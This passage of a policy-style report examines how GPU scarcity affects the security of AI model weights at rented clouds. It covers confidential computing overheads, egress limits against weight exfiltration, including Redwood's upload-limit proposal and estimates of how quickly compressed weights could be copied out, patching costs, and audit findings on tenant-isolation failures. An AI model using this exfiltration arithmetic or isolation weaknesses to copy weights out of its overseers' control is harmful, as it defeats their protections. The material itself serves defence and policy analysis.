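Brackett concludes in her brief for the Atlantic Council that the organisations building the most consequential AI systems "lack the ability to demand transparency" from their infrastructure. Nebius's results support this only indirectly, because they show that customers accepted worse financial terms but not whether those customers also gave up audits or other security demands.

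A provider with more bargaining power because compute is scarce may still profit from adding security. Suppose a security control costs the provider $1 million and is worth $5 million to the customer. The provider can install it, charge an extra $4 million and make $3 million more than it would without it. In this case the shortage makes security more expensive for the customer, but the customer still gets it.

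Besides the problem of checking that the control works, such a deal can fail because the provider cannot quickly hire the engineers it needs, or because installing the control would delay the handover. A provider with a queue of customers may prefer to have its engineers open the next cluster.

Large customers have more influence than small ones. According to McKinsey, one or two customers account for more than half of some neoclouds' revenue. A customer of that size can probably still insist on an audit during a shortage, because losing it would seriously hurt the provider's revenue. The provider can easily replace a start-up that wants 64 GPUs for six months.

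### Early handover and reused machines

A provider usually starts to earn rent only when a customer can use the machines, and many neoclouds have little money to spare. In McKinsey's example of a bare-metal provider, operating profit after depreciation is only about 8 per cent of revenue, and the provider's returns disappear if it rents out less than 80 per cent of its capacity. Some providers also have large debts. Waters (2026) says in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a blog post on AI finance, that Nscale's debt rose from $137.4 million to $5.5 billion between the end of June and the end of September.

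These pressures give a provider good reason to hand over a cluster before it finishes checking the security settings. One neocloud told Nanos and colleagues that a network security key was missing because it had rushed to give them the machines. But they were reviewers testing the service, so this case doesn't show that a shortage caused the rush.

The same pressure applies when machines pass from one customer to the next. If another customer is waiting, a provider that rents out B200s at $9.52 an hour each loses about $228,000 in rent for every day that 1,000 of them are out of use for wiping and testing. When machines are plentiful, the provider can clean one set while the next customer uses another.

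Nanos and colleagues found providers that passed machines from one customer to the next without setting them up from scratch. They attribute this to a lack of automation for reinstalling the firmware and operating system. The lack of automation is a sign of an immature provider and could occur in any market, although scarcity makes the time saved by skipping this step more valuable.

Subletting adds another company between the provider and the user. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard of customers who divided their clusters and rented out the parts. A subtenant relies on both the cloud provider and the main tenant to keep its data separate from everyone else's, and the main tenant may have no experience running a shared cloud.

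Companies still sublet servers even though supply eased in the autumn. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers know of AI start-ups that may have rented too much. World Journal's summary mentions a well-known start-up that had begun to resell its surplus. So companies sublet in a shortage because prices are high, and in a surplus to recover their costs. Falling rents could also lead a provider with large debts to cut its security staff to stay in business.

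### More suppliers for the same weights

A developer that cannot get enough chips from one cloud has to use several. The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's main compute deals, as the companies announced them or the press reported them. The amounts are headline commitments, and those from 2025 may have changed since.

| Developer | Supplier | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate partners, including Oracle and SoftBank | January 2025 | Planned investment of $500 billion in data centres |
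| OpenAI | Oracle | 2025 | Reported $300 billion over about five years |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of additional cloud services |
| OpenAI | AWS | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years |
| Anthropic | AWS | November 2024 | Main cloud and training partner |
| Anthropic | Google | October 2025 | Up to one million of Google's AI chips |
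| Anthropic | Microsoft | November 2025 | $30 billion of cloud services |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | May 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |

Adding these amounts together would count some of the money twice, because the Stargate plan and the Oracle contract overlap. It's also impossible to tell from a contract which models run where. But any supplier that a developer uses for training or inference holds at least one copy of the weights.

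In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists its new providers among the reasons its weights will become harder to protect. This is the best evidence that scarcity affects security, because it comes from a developer that knows its own suppliers. Anthropic does not say that it relaxed its requirements for them, but adding suppliers can give a developer more places to defend even if it holds them all to the same standard.

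One contract can also involve several companies. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscale clouds often rent capacity from a neocloud and resell it to an AI developer. Hyperscale clouds have better credit than neoclouds, so their name on the contract helps the neocloud borrow to build the cluster. The neocloud may rent the building from a former bitcoin miner, and a site built for mining may not have the searches and visitor controls that RAND recommends for protecting model weights.

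There are also signs that some companies are cutting back on outside providers. Waters cites a CNBC report that Microsoft is cutting its neocloud partners to a few key suppliers while it builds more capacity of its own. Anthropic will reportedly not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, though Musk said that Anthropic was likely to keep renting and might want much more. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google allow either customer to cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to NOWnews. A short notice period lets a developer leave a provider if it is dissatisfied with the provider's security. But another customer may soon be using the same machines, so the developer has to be sure that none of its data remains on them.

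### When a less secure offer pays

Suppose an AI company has two offers. A provider with good security can deliver a cluster in ten weeks, and one with weaker security can deliver it now. If the offers are otherwise equal, a company that cares only about its own expected profit takes the faster one when:

value of the time gained > added probability of theft × the company's own loss from a theft

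In a hypothetical example, getting the cluster sooner is worth $20 million, the less secure provider adds two percentage points to the probability of theft, and a theft would cost the company $500 million. The added expected loss is 2 per cent of $500 million, or $10 million, so the company is $10 million better off on average if it takes the less secure offer.

Scarcity affects this decision mainly by making the secure provider slower to deliver. The $20 million might be the value of a ten-week head start at $2 million a week. If the secure provider could deliver after only four weeks, the head start would be worth $8 million, less than the expected loss, and the company would wait. If companies reason this way, the easing of supply in November should have made some of them more selective.

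The company's calculation leaves out losses to other people. A criminal group could use a stolen model to attack hospitals, or the thief could take customers' data along with the weights. If these losses come to $2 billion, the total loss from a theft is $2.5 billion.

| | The company alone | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the time gained | $20 million | $20 million |
| Loss if a theft happens | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
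| Expected loss from two points of added risk | $10 million | $50 million |
| Average result of taking the faster offer | Gain of $10 million | Loss of $30 million |
| Added risk at which the offer stops paying | 4 points | 0.8 points |

When the added risk is between 0.8 and 4 percentage points, the company gains from a deal that makes society as a whole worse off. If the law made the company pay for $500 million of the harm to others, its expected loss would double to $20 million and it would no longer gain from the faster offer.

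The gap is wider for a small company. A start-up worth $100 million can't lose much more than that, because it would go bankrupt first. Its own expected loss from the same two percentage points of risk is only $2 million, although the harm to others could be just as large. It also has the least power to demand better terms from a provider.

The time gained may also be worth more or less to society than to the company. If $15 million of the $20 million comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor, most of the company's gain is the competitor's loss. But getting a better model ten weeks earlier may be worth more to users than what they pay for it.

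A company in a hurry can also take the fast offer and pay to make it more secure. Suppose the provider will install a control for $3 million that cuts the added risk from 2 points to 0.5. The company's expected loss falls to $2.5 million. After paying for the control, the company is $14.5 million better off, compared with $10 million without it. Society also gains $4.5 million. Speed and security conflict much less when the provider is willing to sell the control and the customer can verify it.

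The added probability of theft is, in practice, the least reliable number in this calculation. A company can estimate what ten weeks of delay would cost in lost sales, but it usually has no good way to tell whether a provider adds half a percentage point of risk or five points. If it assumes half a point and the true figure is five, the expected loss is $25 million instead of $2.5 million, and the deal is bad even for the company.

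### Scarcity, haste and inexperience

None of this evidence isolates the effect of scarcity. A developer may skip an audit because GPUs are hard to find, because a competitor is about to release a better model, or because nobody on its staff knows what to ask. A new provider may leave out a security control because customers are waiting, or because its engineers have never run a shared cloud.

Brackett's brief draws on a workshop, so her claim may reflect what people in the industry have seen. But the workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, and readers cannot tell who made the claim or whether anyone gave an example.

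The large developers still ask about security. Nanos and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that security chiefs at new AI companies were joining contract negotiations. They also wrote that the leading developers rent bare-metal clusters, require every user and program to prove its identity even inside the network, and generally give the cloud operator read-only access. These demands come from the same group of buyers that was competing for scarce chips, which is evidence against a strong version of Brackett's claim.

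Security isn't the only reason for these arrangements. SemiAnalysis says that AI developers choose bare metal because their engineers can tune more of the system and get more performance for the money. Read-only access stops an operator's employee from changing the developer's systems, but somebody who wants to steal weights only needs to read them, so how well it protects against theft depends on what the operator can still read.

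Comparing contracts would be a better test. GPUs were almost impossible to find in March 2026 and much easier to find in late November. If the same buyers obtained more audit rights and longer acceptance checks in November than in March, scarcity would be a plausible cause of the weaker terms in March. The Hugging Face breach in July would complicate this comparison, because it gave every buyer a new reason to ask about security. A researcher could partly correct for that by comparing buyers of different sizes, since news of the breach reached all of them, while the shortage probably weakened the bargaining position of small companies more than that of large ones.

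## What protection costs in computing power and time

A security control that slows GPUs down matters more when GPUs are scarce, because the customer cannot easily rent more to replace the lost capacity. The size of the slowdown depends on the control, the job and how well engineers have set up the software.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Ordinary encryption leaves the weights readable while a model is running. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect them during that time. The server's processor runs the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory and keeps the encryption key from the provider's hypervisor and operating system. Nvidia's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPUs, their connection to the processor and the links between GPUs in the same server.

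Before the developer sends a key to a distant machine, it needs evidence that the machine is really in this state. The exchange works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and copies them to the provider's server. The key stays with a key service that the developer trusts.
2. The server starts in confidential mode, and its hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
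3. The server asks for the key, and the key service sends a single-use challenge so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
4. The chips sign a report containing the challenge and the fingerprint. This step is attestation, and anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's maker.
5. The key service checks the signatures, whether the maker has withdrawn any certificates, and whether the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved.
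6. If everything matches, the service sends the key in a form that only this workload can open. The server then decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

If any check fails, the provider has only an encrypted file it cannot use. The developer still has to trust the chipmakers and its own software. If a flaw in the program that serves the model lets outsiders run commands, those commands also run inside the protected memory.

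### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this exchange called the Weight Custody Manifest. It suits developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines or in a national cloud, where only a contract would otherwise protect the model. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the key service releases the key only to machines that meet them. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions later change.

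Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the key service and the workload in one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip checking the GPU's signature. Passing them confirms that the code follows the standard's rules, but a developer would have to test the real hardware separately.

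Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges that its standard does not solve the problem. If an attacker extracts a chip's signing key, a key service cannot distinguish the attacker's signatures from the chip's own. The attacker could then make an unprotected machine look protected and receive the key to the weights. Checking for withdrawn certificates helps only after the chip's maker has learned of the theft.

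Confidential computing protects better against a remote intruder or a curious administrator than against a technician who has time alone with the server. A developer that rents its machines therefore still depends on the provider's guards and repair procedures.

### How much confidential computing slows a model

The most detailed measurements for a recent GPU come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same models on the same server of eight B200 chips, with and without confidential mode. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably wants the performance loss to look small, but they also published the configurations that performed badly.

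| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, software adapted to confidential mode | Under 1% of output in the main test, 6.5% at worst |
| One GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% of output |
| Large model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% of output |
| Same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% of output |
| Same model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% of output |
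| Training on eight GPUs | Each step takes 11 to 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |

In confidential mode, the GPU's calculations run at almost full speed. The delays come from communication, including the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, which each take at least 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the processor sent about 181 commands for every step of the model, and each step took 2.4 times as long as it did without confidential mode. When the software recorded all the commands for a step and sent them as one bundle, the step took only 4 per cent longer.

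The worst result in the table has a similar cause. Standard serving software copies out each word it produces while the GPU starts on the next, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a background process, which removed nearly all of the loss.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows the links by 10 to 18 per cent, and software can't remove this slowdown. Training is affected most because the GPUs exchange corrections at every step. In inference, most of the delay occurs while the model processes the prompt, so the average delay per word is smaller for long answers.

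To keep the same output, a customer has to rent more GPUs. For a service with 1,000 B200s, a 3 per cent loss of output means renting about 31 more, which would cost about $2.6 million a year at the late-November price of $9.52 an hour each. A 39 per cent loss would mean about 640 more GPUs and $53 million a year. Most of the possible expense therefore comes from unsuitable software, which a developer with good engineers can avoid.

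Studies of the older H100 report different performance losses. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests together. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found almost no loss for a model with 70 billion weights on the H100, and larger losses on its successor, the H200.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports the highest figures for the H100, from tests of two models on Google Cloud. It puts the drop in output at 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, measured against the slower, protected speed. As a share of normal output, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent.

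Wang and colleagues also found that in confidential mode users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first word of an answer. This probably exaggerates the delay on a normal day. The researchers sent the smaller model ten requests a second, but it completed only about 1.5 a second in a separate test, so requests probably spent most of the wait in a queue. Under lighter load, confidential mode sometimes produced the first word sooner. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity at first, then measuring the real workload.

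These percentages omit some drawbacks. Loading the weights takes much longer, because data moves from the processor to each B200 at about 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. A 1-terabyte model spread over eight GPUs would take about 36 seconds to load instead of 2.4, which matters only if the service often switches models. Confidential mode also disables the tools engineers use to see where a GPU loses time, because the timings those tools record could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid left out the time needed to perform attestation and start the protected machine.

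In May 2024 RAND listed confidential computing among the measures that developers should adopt first, and said all of them were feasible within a year. Anthropic listed ten controls in its August 2026 risk report, and confidential computing was not among them. Anthropic may still use it in places, but a performance loss of a few per cent would not explain leaving it out.

### Memory isolation and fast networks

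Large training runs use many servers, and the fastest way to connect them is to let each network card read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data has to travel from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure this detour, so their training figures apply only to a single server. The same 11 to 13 per cent slowdown would have added six or seven days to Solar Open's 55-day training run, and with sixty servers the delay would probably have been greater. The industry is working on a standard that would bring network cards inside the protected area and restore the direct path, but Asad and Grunseid's hardware and drivers did not yet support it.

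One claim is that GPU cloud operators turn off memory isolation to gain performance. The benchmark shows why they might want to, since with isolation on, the direct path is unavailable and the protected one is slower. Asad and Grunseid also assert that most operators would give up confidentiality if keeping it halved their output. But they tested one server and did not survey operators, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

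An operator that leaves confidential mode off asks customers to trust its staff and software. An operator that disables the ordinary barriers between programs and devices could also expose customers to one another. Disabling those barriers is much more dangerous on a shared server than on a bare-metal server with only one customer.

### Egress limits and copying time

An egress limit works by simple arithmetic:

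time to copy = file size ÷ permitted rate

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy it at that size, and how long it would take if the thief could first shrink each weight to a single bit.

| Size of the copy | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (one byte per weight) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
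| 125 GB (one bit per weight) | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The second row is possible in principle because a thief can accept a lower-quality copy that would be too slow or awkward for a commercial service. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) claims reductions of 16 to 100 times, but its main quality tests used models with only 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Reducing the usual two bytes per weight by a factor of 16 gives the one bit in the table.

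If the security team has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs 9.3 days has a 38 per cent chance of finishing undetected, compared with 89 per cent for a thief who needs 28 hours.

A developer can lower the limit on outgoing data only so far, because answers to users must also leave the data centre. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post, estimates that OpenAI sends out roughly 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit just high enough for that traffic would let a thief copy the model in about a day. The estimate is rough because it scales up public figures from a smaller service by a guessed factor. It also assumes that all traffic leaves through one exit, but a developer could set a separate limit for each site.

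One day is also the worst case, because it assumes the thief uses the whole allowance. That would block every user's answers, and somebody would notice. A thief who could take only 1 per cent of the traffic unnoticed would need 100 days to make the copy.

Developers can also use compression. A language model can predict most of an ordinary answer, so the data centre only has to send the parts that a similar model outside would get wrong. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), by Roy Rinberg and four colleagues, reduced chatbot conversations to about 18 per cent of their size with a general model and about 9 per cent with models adapted to each subject. A developer that achieved the lower figure could set its limit on outgoing data about ten times lower, so a theft that would take one day in the worst case would take ten. That would roughly cancel the thief's gain from shrinking the weights.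 But a model has to process every answer once on each side of the barrier, which uses more of the scarce compute.

The same paper tests a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the barrier writes the answer and a large model inside replies to ten yes-or-no questions about it. The method corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Rinberg's blog post says the method is not ready for real use.

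In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt made an early case for limiting how much data can leave a data centre. He suggested keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre, placing researchers on a network next to it, and counting the outgoing data with several independent devices. Greenblatt, who wrote that he was not a security expert, gave a 25 per cent chance that such limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals the weights over the network, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful layer of defence.

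A developer can check the content of the data leaving a server as well as the amount. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose testing whether the model could have produced the answers a server sends. They say this adds very little overhead, based on tests with models of 3 to 30 billion weights.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company had introduced preliminary egress limits by May 2025. To set them, Anthropic had to work out how data leaves its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions. It hopes eventually to make the limits so low that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

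The main drawback of a strict limit on outgoing data is that it also blocks legitimate work. At 10 megabits per second, transferring one of Solar Open's 1.3-terabyte checkpoints would take 12 days. A developer that uses several clouds therefore needs a faster channel for moving its models, and has to guard that channel closely.

Limits on outgoing data give small files little protection. The weights added in a fine-tuning configuration may take up only 100 megabytes. If an office normally sends out 1 gigabyte a day, a thief using all of that bandwidth could copy the weights in 2.4 hours.

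### Patching a running cluster

Installing a security update costs money because GPUs stand idle while their servers restart:

idle cost = number of GPUs × hours idle × hourly price

Suppose a cluster of 1,000 B200s needs two hours to install an update, restart and pass its checks. The training run then takes half an hour to load, as Solar Open's did. At $9.52 per GPU-hour, the update costs 1,000 × 2.5 × $9.52, or $23,800. With H100s at October's price of $2.74, it would cost $6,850.

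Engineers can also update a few servers at a time, which is called a rolling update. This suits inference because a service with 125 servers that updates five at a time loses only 4 per cent of its capacity at any moment, and users may not notice. If each server is still out of use for two and a half hours, the total idle cost is the same $23,800. But the last five servers wait 60 hours for their update, during which an attacker can exploit the flaw on them.

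In training, a rolling update can cost more than stopping once, because the GPUs work in step and the whole run stops when a server leaves. Suppose the cluster has six spare servers, and the engineers update the spares, swap them in for six others, and repeat. Covering all 125 servers takes 21 swaps. If each swap requires half an hour of reloading, 1,000 GPUs are idle for a total of 10.5 hours, which costs about $100,000.

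Installing an update is cheaper when a hardware failure has already stopped training. Solar Open's training stopped unexpectedly about once every 56 hours, and the run had to reload each time. A team that installed an update during one of these stops would pay for only the two extra hours, or $19,040. It would usually wait a few days at most for the next stop, but a flaw that attackers are already using may be too urgent for that.

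Even stopping the whole cluster every month would take only 30 hours a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its time. Idle GPUs are therefore a poor reason to leave a known flaw unpatched for months, as happens on some clusters. The risk that a new driver or kernel will crash or slow the run is a better reason for delay. Engineers need time to test each update, as they did with the Linux kernel at the Swiss centre that trained Apertus.

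### Security and the speed of research

The protections so far mostly take up machine time. Isolation and restricted access also take up researchers' time, which is harder to measure. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, has warned that stronger protection could slow OpenAI and Anthropic down. World Journal's Chinese-language summary, *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, reports that she also expects a real economic cost. She does not conclude that the companies should leave their security as it is, and Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that she wants the US government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and security expertise.

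People trying to build the strongest protection also worry about speed. Thiergart (2025) co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants to make SL5 possible within three years. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, she said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Government security clearances take too long, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She also left open whether a model could serve users at all under SL5.

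In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that a measure that slowed a company's research by half would be untenable, because no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. He also argues that requiring security clearances for everyone would not work, because many important staff are not US citizens. He suspects that protecting most research methods would be too burdensome.

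He makes an exception for the weights of the most capable models. These files are large and few people need to copy them, so a company can guard them strictly without restricting most other work. He also expects the burden to shrink if companies and governments develop security tools together, since each company would no longer have to solve the same problems alone.

The research time lost to a security measure depends on how many researchers it affects. In a hypothetical company, 500 researchers each work 40 hours a week, and 20 of them can copy the weights. If stricter controls take five hours a week from each of those 20, the company loses 0.5 per cent of its research time. If compartmentalisation takes five hours a week from each of the 500, it loses 12.5 per cent. The real loss from compartmentalisation could be larger, because researchers cannot build on results they never hear about.

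Some of Brundage's comparisons are weaker. He points out that companies protect the private keys behind internet security even though billions of people rely on them, but a key, unlike model weights in use, never has to leave a small protected device. His comparison with nuclear weapons has a similar problem, because states keep the weapons ready without using them every day.

Brundage also wrote that confidential computing at the time could not handle production-size models and needed much more testing against serious attackers. Asad and Grunseid have since run models with up to 397 billion weights in confidential mode, which answers much of the concern about size. They measured only speed and assumed the protection works, so their results don't show how well it would withstand serious attackers.

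Other people doubt that anyone can protect constantly used model weights from a state that makes stealing them a priority. Such a state can recruit employees, tamper with suppliers and break into networks. These sceptics also expect companies to reject the strictest measures as too disruptive, adopt weaker ones and treat those as equivalent. Some of the experts RAND consulted were similarly pessimistic about stopping the most capable states.

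Protection that only delays a theft can still be worthwhile, even if the sceptics are right about those states. If open-weight models catch up in about three months, delaying a theft by that long removes much of the stolen copy's commercial value.

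## What security tests of specialist GPU clouds found

Model weights on a rented server need protection from the provider's other customers as well as from outside hackers. SemiAnalysis tested how well providers separate their customers, known as tenant isolation, between April and July 2026 while preparing a new edition of its GPU cloud ratings. Twenty-five providers supplied 32 clusters for the main tests. The testers worked from a customer's position and looked only for settings the provider had misconfigured and for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. Nanos and colleagues published the findings on 30 August.

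The testers found failures at all five points where a GPU cloud has to keep customers apart: the servers that run their programs, the control plane, the network between GPUs, the storage and monitoring systems, and the firmware and network cards.

### Containers and virtual machines

If a provider uses only containers to separate customers on one server, a customer who breaks out and takes over the shared core of the operating system can reach every other customer on the machine. GPU servers add another risk because the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU, runs a setup program with full administrator rights whenever a container starts.

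In 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found that this setup program accepted settings from the container it was preparing. Customers supply their own containers, so a malicious customer could use those settings to gain administrator rights over the whole server. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The danger was greatest in services where customers shared GPU servers, because an attacker could have copied or altered other customers' models.

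Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. The new version of the toolkit stops containers from passing such settings to the setup program. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA warned that an attacker could gain higher privileges, read or tamper with data, or interrupt the service.

SemiAnalysis ran its tests nine to twelve months later. At several providers, a harmless version of the attack still escaped its container and gained administrator rights. These providers had put the container inside a virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, so the testers controlled the virtual machine but not the physical server underneath. If a virtual machine holds only one customer's containers, an intruder who escapes a container still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach other customers.

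Nanos and colleagues did not try to break out of the virtual machines, so the tests don't show how strong that second barrier was. They consider virtual machines safer than containers but still risky as the only separation between customers on shared hardware. Wiz also advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. NVIDIA's reference design for shared clouds, in *Performance Requirements*, calls for strict isolation between virtual machines when customers share a server.

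Only a handful of the providers had an automated system that watched for new security bulletins. Most of the others updated their software on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Patel, Chen and Nishball wrote in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (2025) that researchers were finding new ways out of GPU containers nearly every month. If one flaw becomes public on a random day each month, and a provider updates once a month, a flaw stays unpatched for about 15 days on average. A cloud that separates customers only by containers would then be exposed about half the time.

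Some providers were much further behind. One that SemiAnalysis rates Bronze, the lowest tier it recommends, failed all four version checks in the comparison. The checks covered NVIDIA's GPU software, two programs that run containers, and network card firmware. The provider's version of Docker, one of the container programs, had a known flaw that could let a malicious container take over the server.

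### The control plane

Many GPU clouds use Kubernetes, software that decides which containers run on which servers. A provider can run one Kubernetes cluster for all its customers and give each one a namespace, a labelled section with its own permissions. The customers' containers may still run on the same servers, so a flaw in the container software can let one customer reach another's containers. Patel and colleagues advised providers to give each customer a separate cluster. CoreWeave had used namespaces in an older service but had already switched to separate clusters.

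A product called vCluster gives each customer what behaves like a private Kubernetes control plane, but in its "shared nodes" mode, several customers still share the underlying servers.

One provider in the audit used this mode. The testers could see the names of other customers' namespaces and details of the physical servers, which made them look further. They found more faults:

- All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date.
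- A network rule that should have blocked traffic between customers by default did not work properly.
- The program that manages containers on each server was reachable from the public internet.

Together, these faults gave an attacker three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials and run code on that customer's machines. The testers built one of these attacks in an afternoon. To avoid attacking a real customer, they had the provider set up a second account, then used the first account to run code on the second account's machines.

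One of the real customers on this cluster was a well-known company that sells access to open-weight models. An intruder could have read the prompts its users sent or changed the answers they received. If a changed answer went to an AI agent that runs commands without asking for approval, the intruder could also have reached the user's own computer. The users had no contract with the cloud provider and may not have known which provider the company used.

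The testers had to follow up several times over a few months before the provider fixed the cluster, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following the recommended setup.

The company behind vCluster replied on 10 September in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), which says that the provider set up the software against the company's written advice. The company designed the shared mode in 2021 for departments inside one large business. For clouds that sell to outside customers, it recommends "private nodes", which give each customer separate servers, and says that each customer's servers also need their own network. In its experience, providers understand that each customer needs a separate control plane but often think rules are enough to separate the programs on a shared server.

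The reply doesn't dispute the findings, and SemiAnalysis had brought in vCluster to help the provider before publishing them. Both companies have an interest in the recommended remedy. vCluster sells products for private nodes and had advertised in June that the SemiAnalysis rating criteria name its product (vCluster, 2026). The technical point is still sound, because a private control plane doesn't stop an escape from a container on a shared server.

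Private nodes became generally available only in August 2025. A provider that adopted vCluster before then would have had to redesign its service to use them, and vCluster says an isolation model is easy to choose early and hard to change later. That may explain why a provider would keep the weaker design, but it doesn't explain why the provider didn't update its software for two years.

### The network between GPUs

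If the fast network between a cluster's GPUs uses Ethernet, the provider can divide it into VLANs, groups of machines that can only reach others in the same group. Many GPU clusters instead use InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, which providers can divide with partition keys.

Each packet on an InfiniBand network carries a partition number, which both the network card and the switch check. A machine can be a full or limited member of a partition, and two members can exchange data unless both are limited. This rule matters most in the default partition, which contains every machine because the network's central controller uses it to reach them all. Oracle makes customers' machines limited members there, so they can reach the controller but not each other.

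Other keys protect the controller's commands. Without them, a customer with administrator rights on a server might be able to reconfigure the network. A provider also has to choose how strictly its devices enforce the main management key. NVIDIA describes settings ranging from full protection to one that lets a machine read a device's details without a key.

The audit describes two failures on such networks. At one provider, the testers had their own partition, but the default partition was still active and the key protecting sensitive queries was not set correctly. They could list 532 server names and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers, and stopped the test there. At another provider, the testers' four servers were full members of both their own partition and the default one. This mistake let them find 80 machines on the network, and it also damaged the service, as their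 four servers failed a basic connection test with each other.

Getting a list of machines is much less serious than copying a customer's weights, and Nanos and colleagues do not report reading other customers' data over either network. But an intruder can use the list to see who else is on the network and which machines to try. Full membership of the default partition also removes a rule that should stop different customers' machines from communicating.

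The provider with 80 visible machines had not set the main management key. It blamed its rush to hand over the machines and said that the cluster had not finished its checks for production use. If paying customers receive machines only after those checks, the missing key is weak evidence about the provider's normal service. The provider also confirmed that a single key of its own gave administrator access to every server in the cluster without a password, so anyone who stole that key could have taken over the whole cluster. Haste is a less convincing explanation for this weakness, which looks more like a design choice than a forgotten step.

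One of the two network findings appears to come from a test in November 2025, before the main audit. After SemiAnalysis published the finding, the provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or soften the sentence about visible endpoints, and said that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

Oracle's account of its network shows how much work a provider may need to do. The designers of InfiniBand assumed that everyone on the network belonged to one trusted organisation, but customers of a bare-metal cloud are strangers with administrator rights on their servers. Such a customer can make a network card identify itself as a different card. Oracle therefore records the identity of every card in the factory and gives the controller a complete map of the network, so that a card with a false identity loses its connection.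 It also gives each device its own management key and changes the keys daily, whereas most installations use one key for the whole network. Oracle's account is not backed by any outside test.

Equipment makers share some of the blame for the failures. In 2025 Patel and colleagues complained that NVIDIA published too little about the security keys and that few people in the industry knew about them. NVIDIA now acknowledges that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. The company has introduced ready-made security profiles, which it says cut setup time from hours or days to minutes.

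### Storage and monitoring

Customers usually share the storage system that holds their checkpoints, and permissions determine which parts each customer can open. Some providers in the audit did not enforce these permissions correctly. Others let customers reach the underlying storage network, which only the provider should use. Nanos and colleagues say these faults revealed information about other customers, but they do not report using them to open anyone's files.

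One provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that showed the state of their four servers and of a machine belonging to somebody else. After reporting this, they found a more serious problem. Apart from that machine, the dashboard hid other customers' data from view, but the key it used to fetch data could read the logs and measurements of every customer on the cloud.

Those customers included banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. The data showed each customer's project names, how busy its GPUs were, how full its storage was and how many requests its models were answering. It also revealed the customers of companies that resold capacity on the platform. The provider stopped exposing the intelligence agency's information within a week, and the testers checked the fix.

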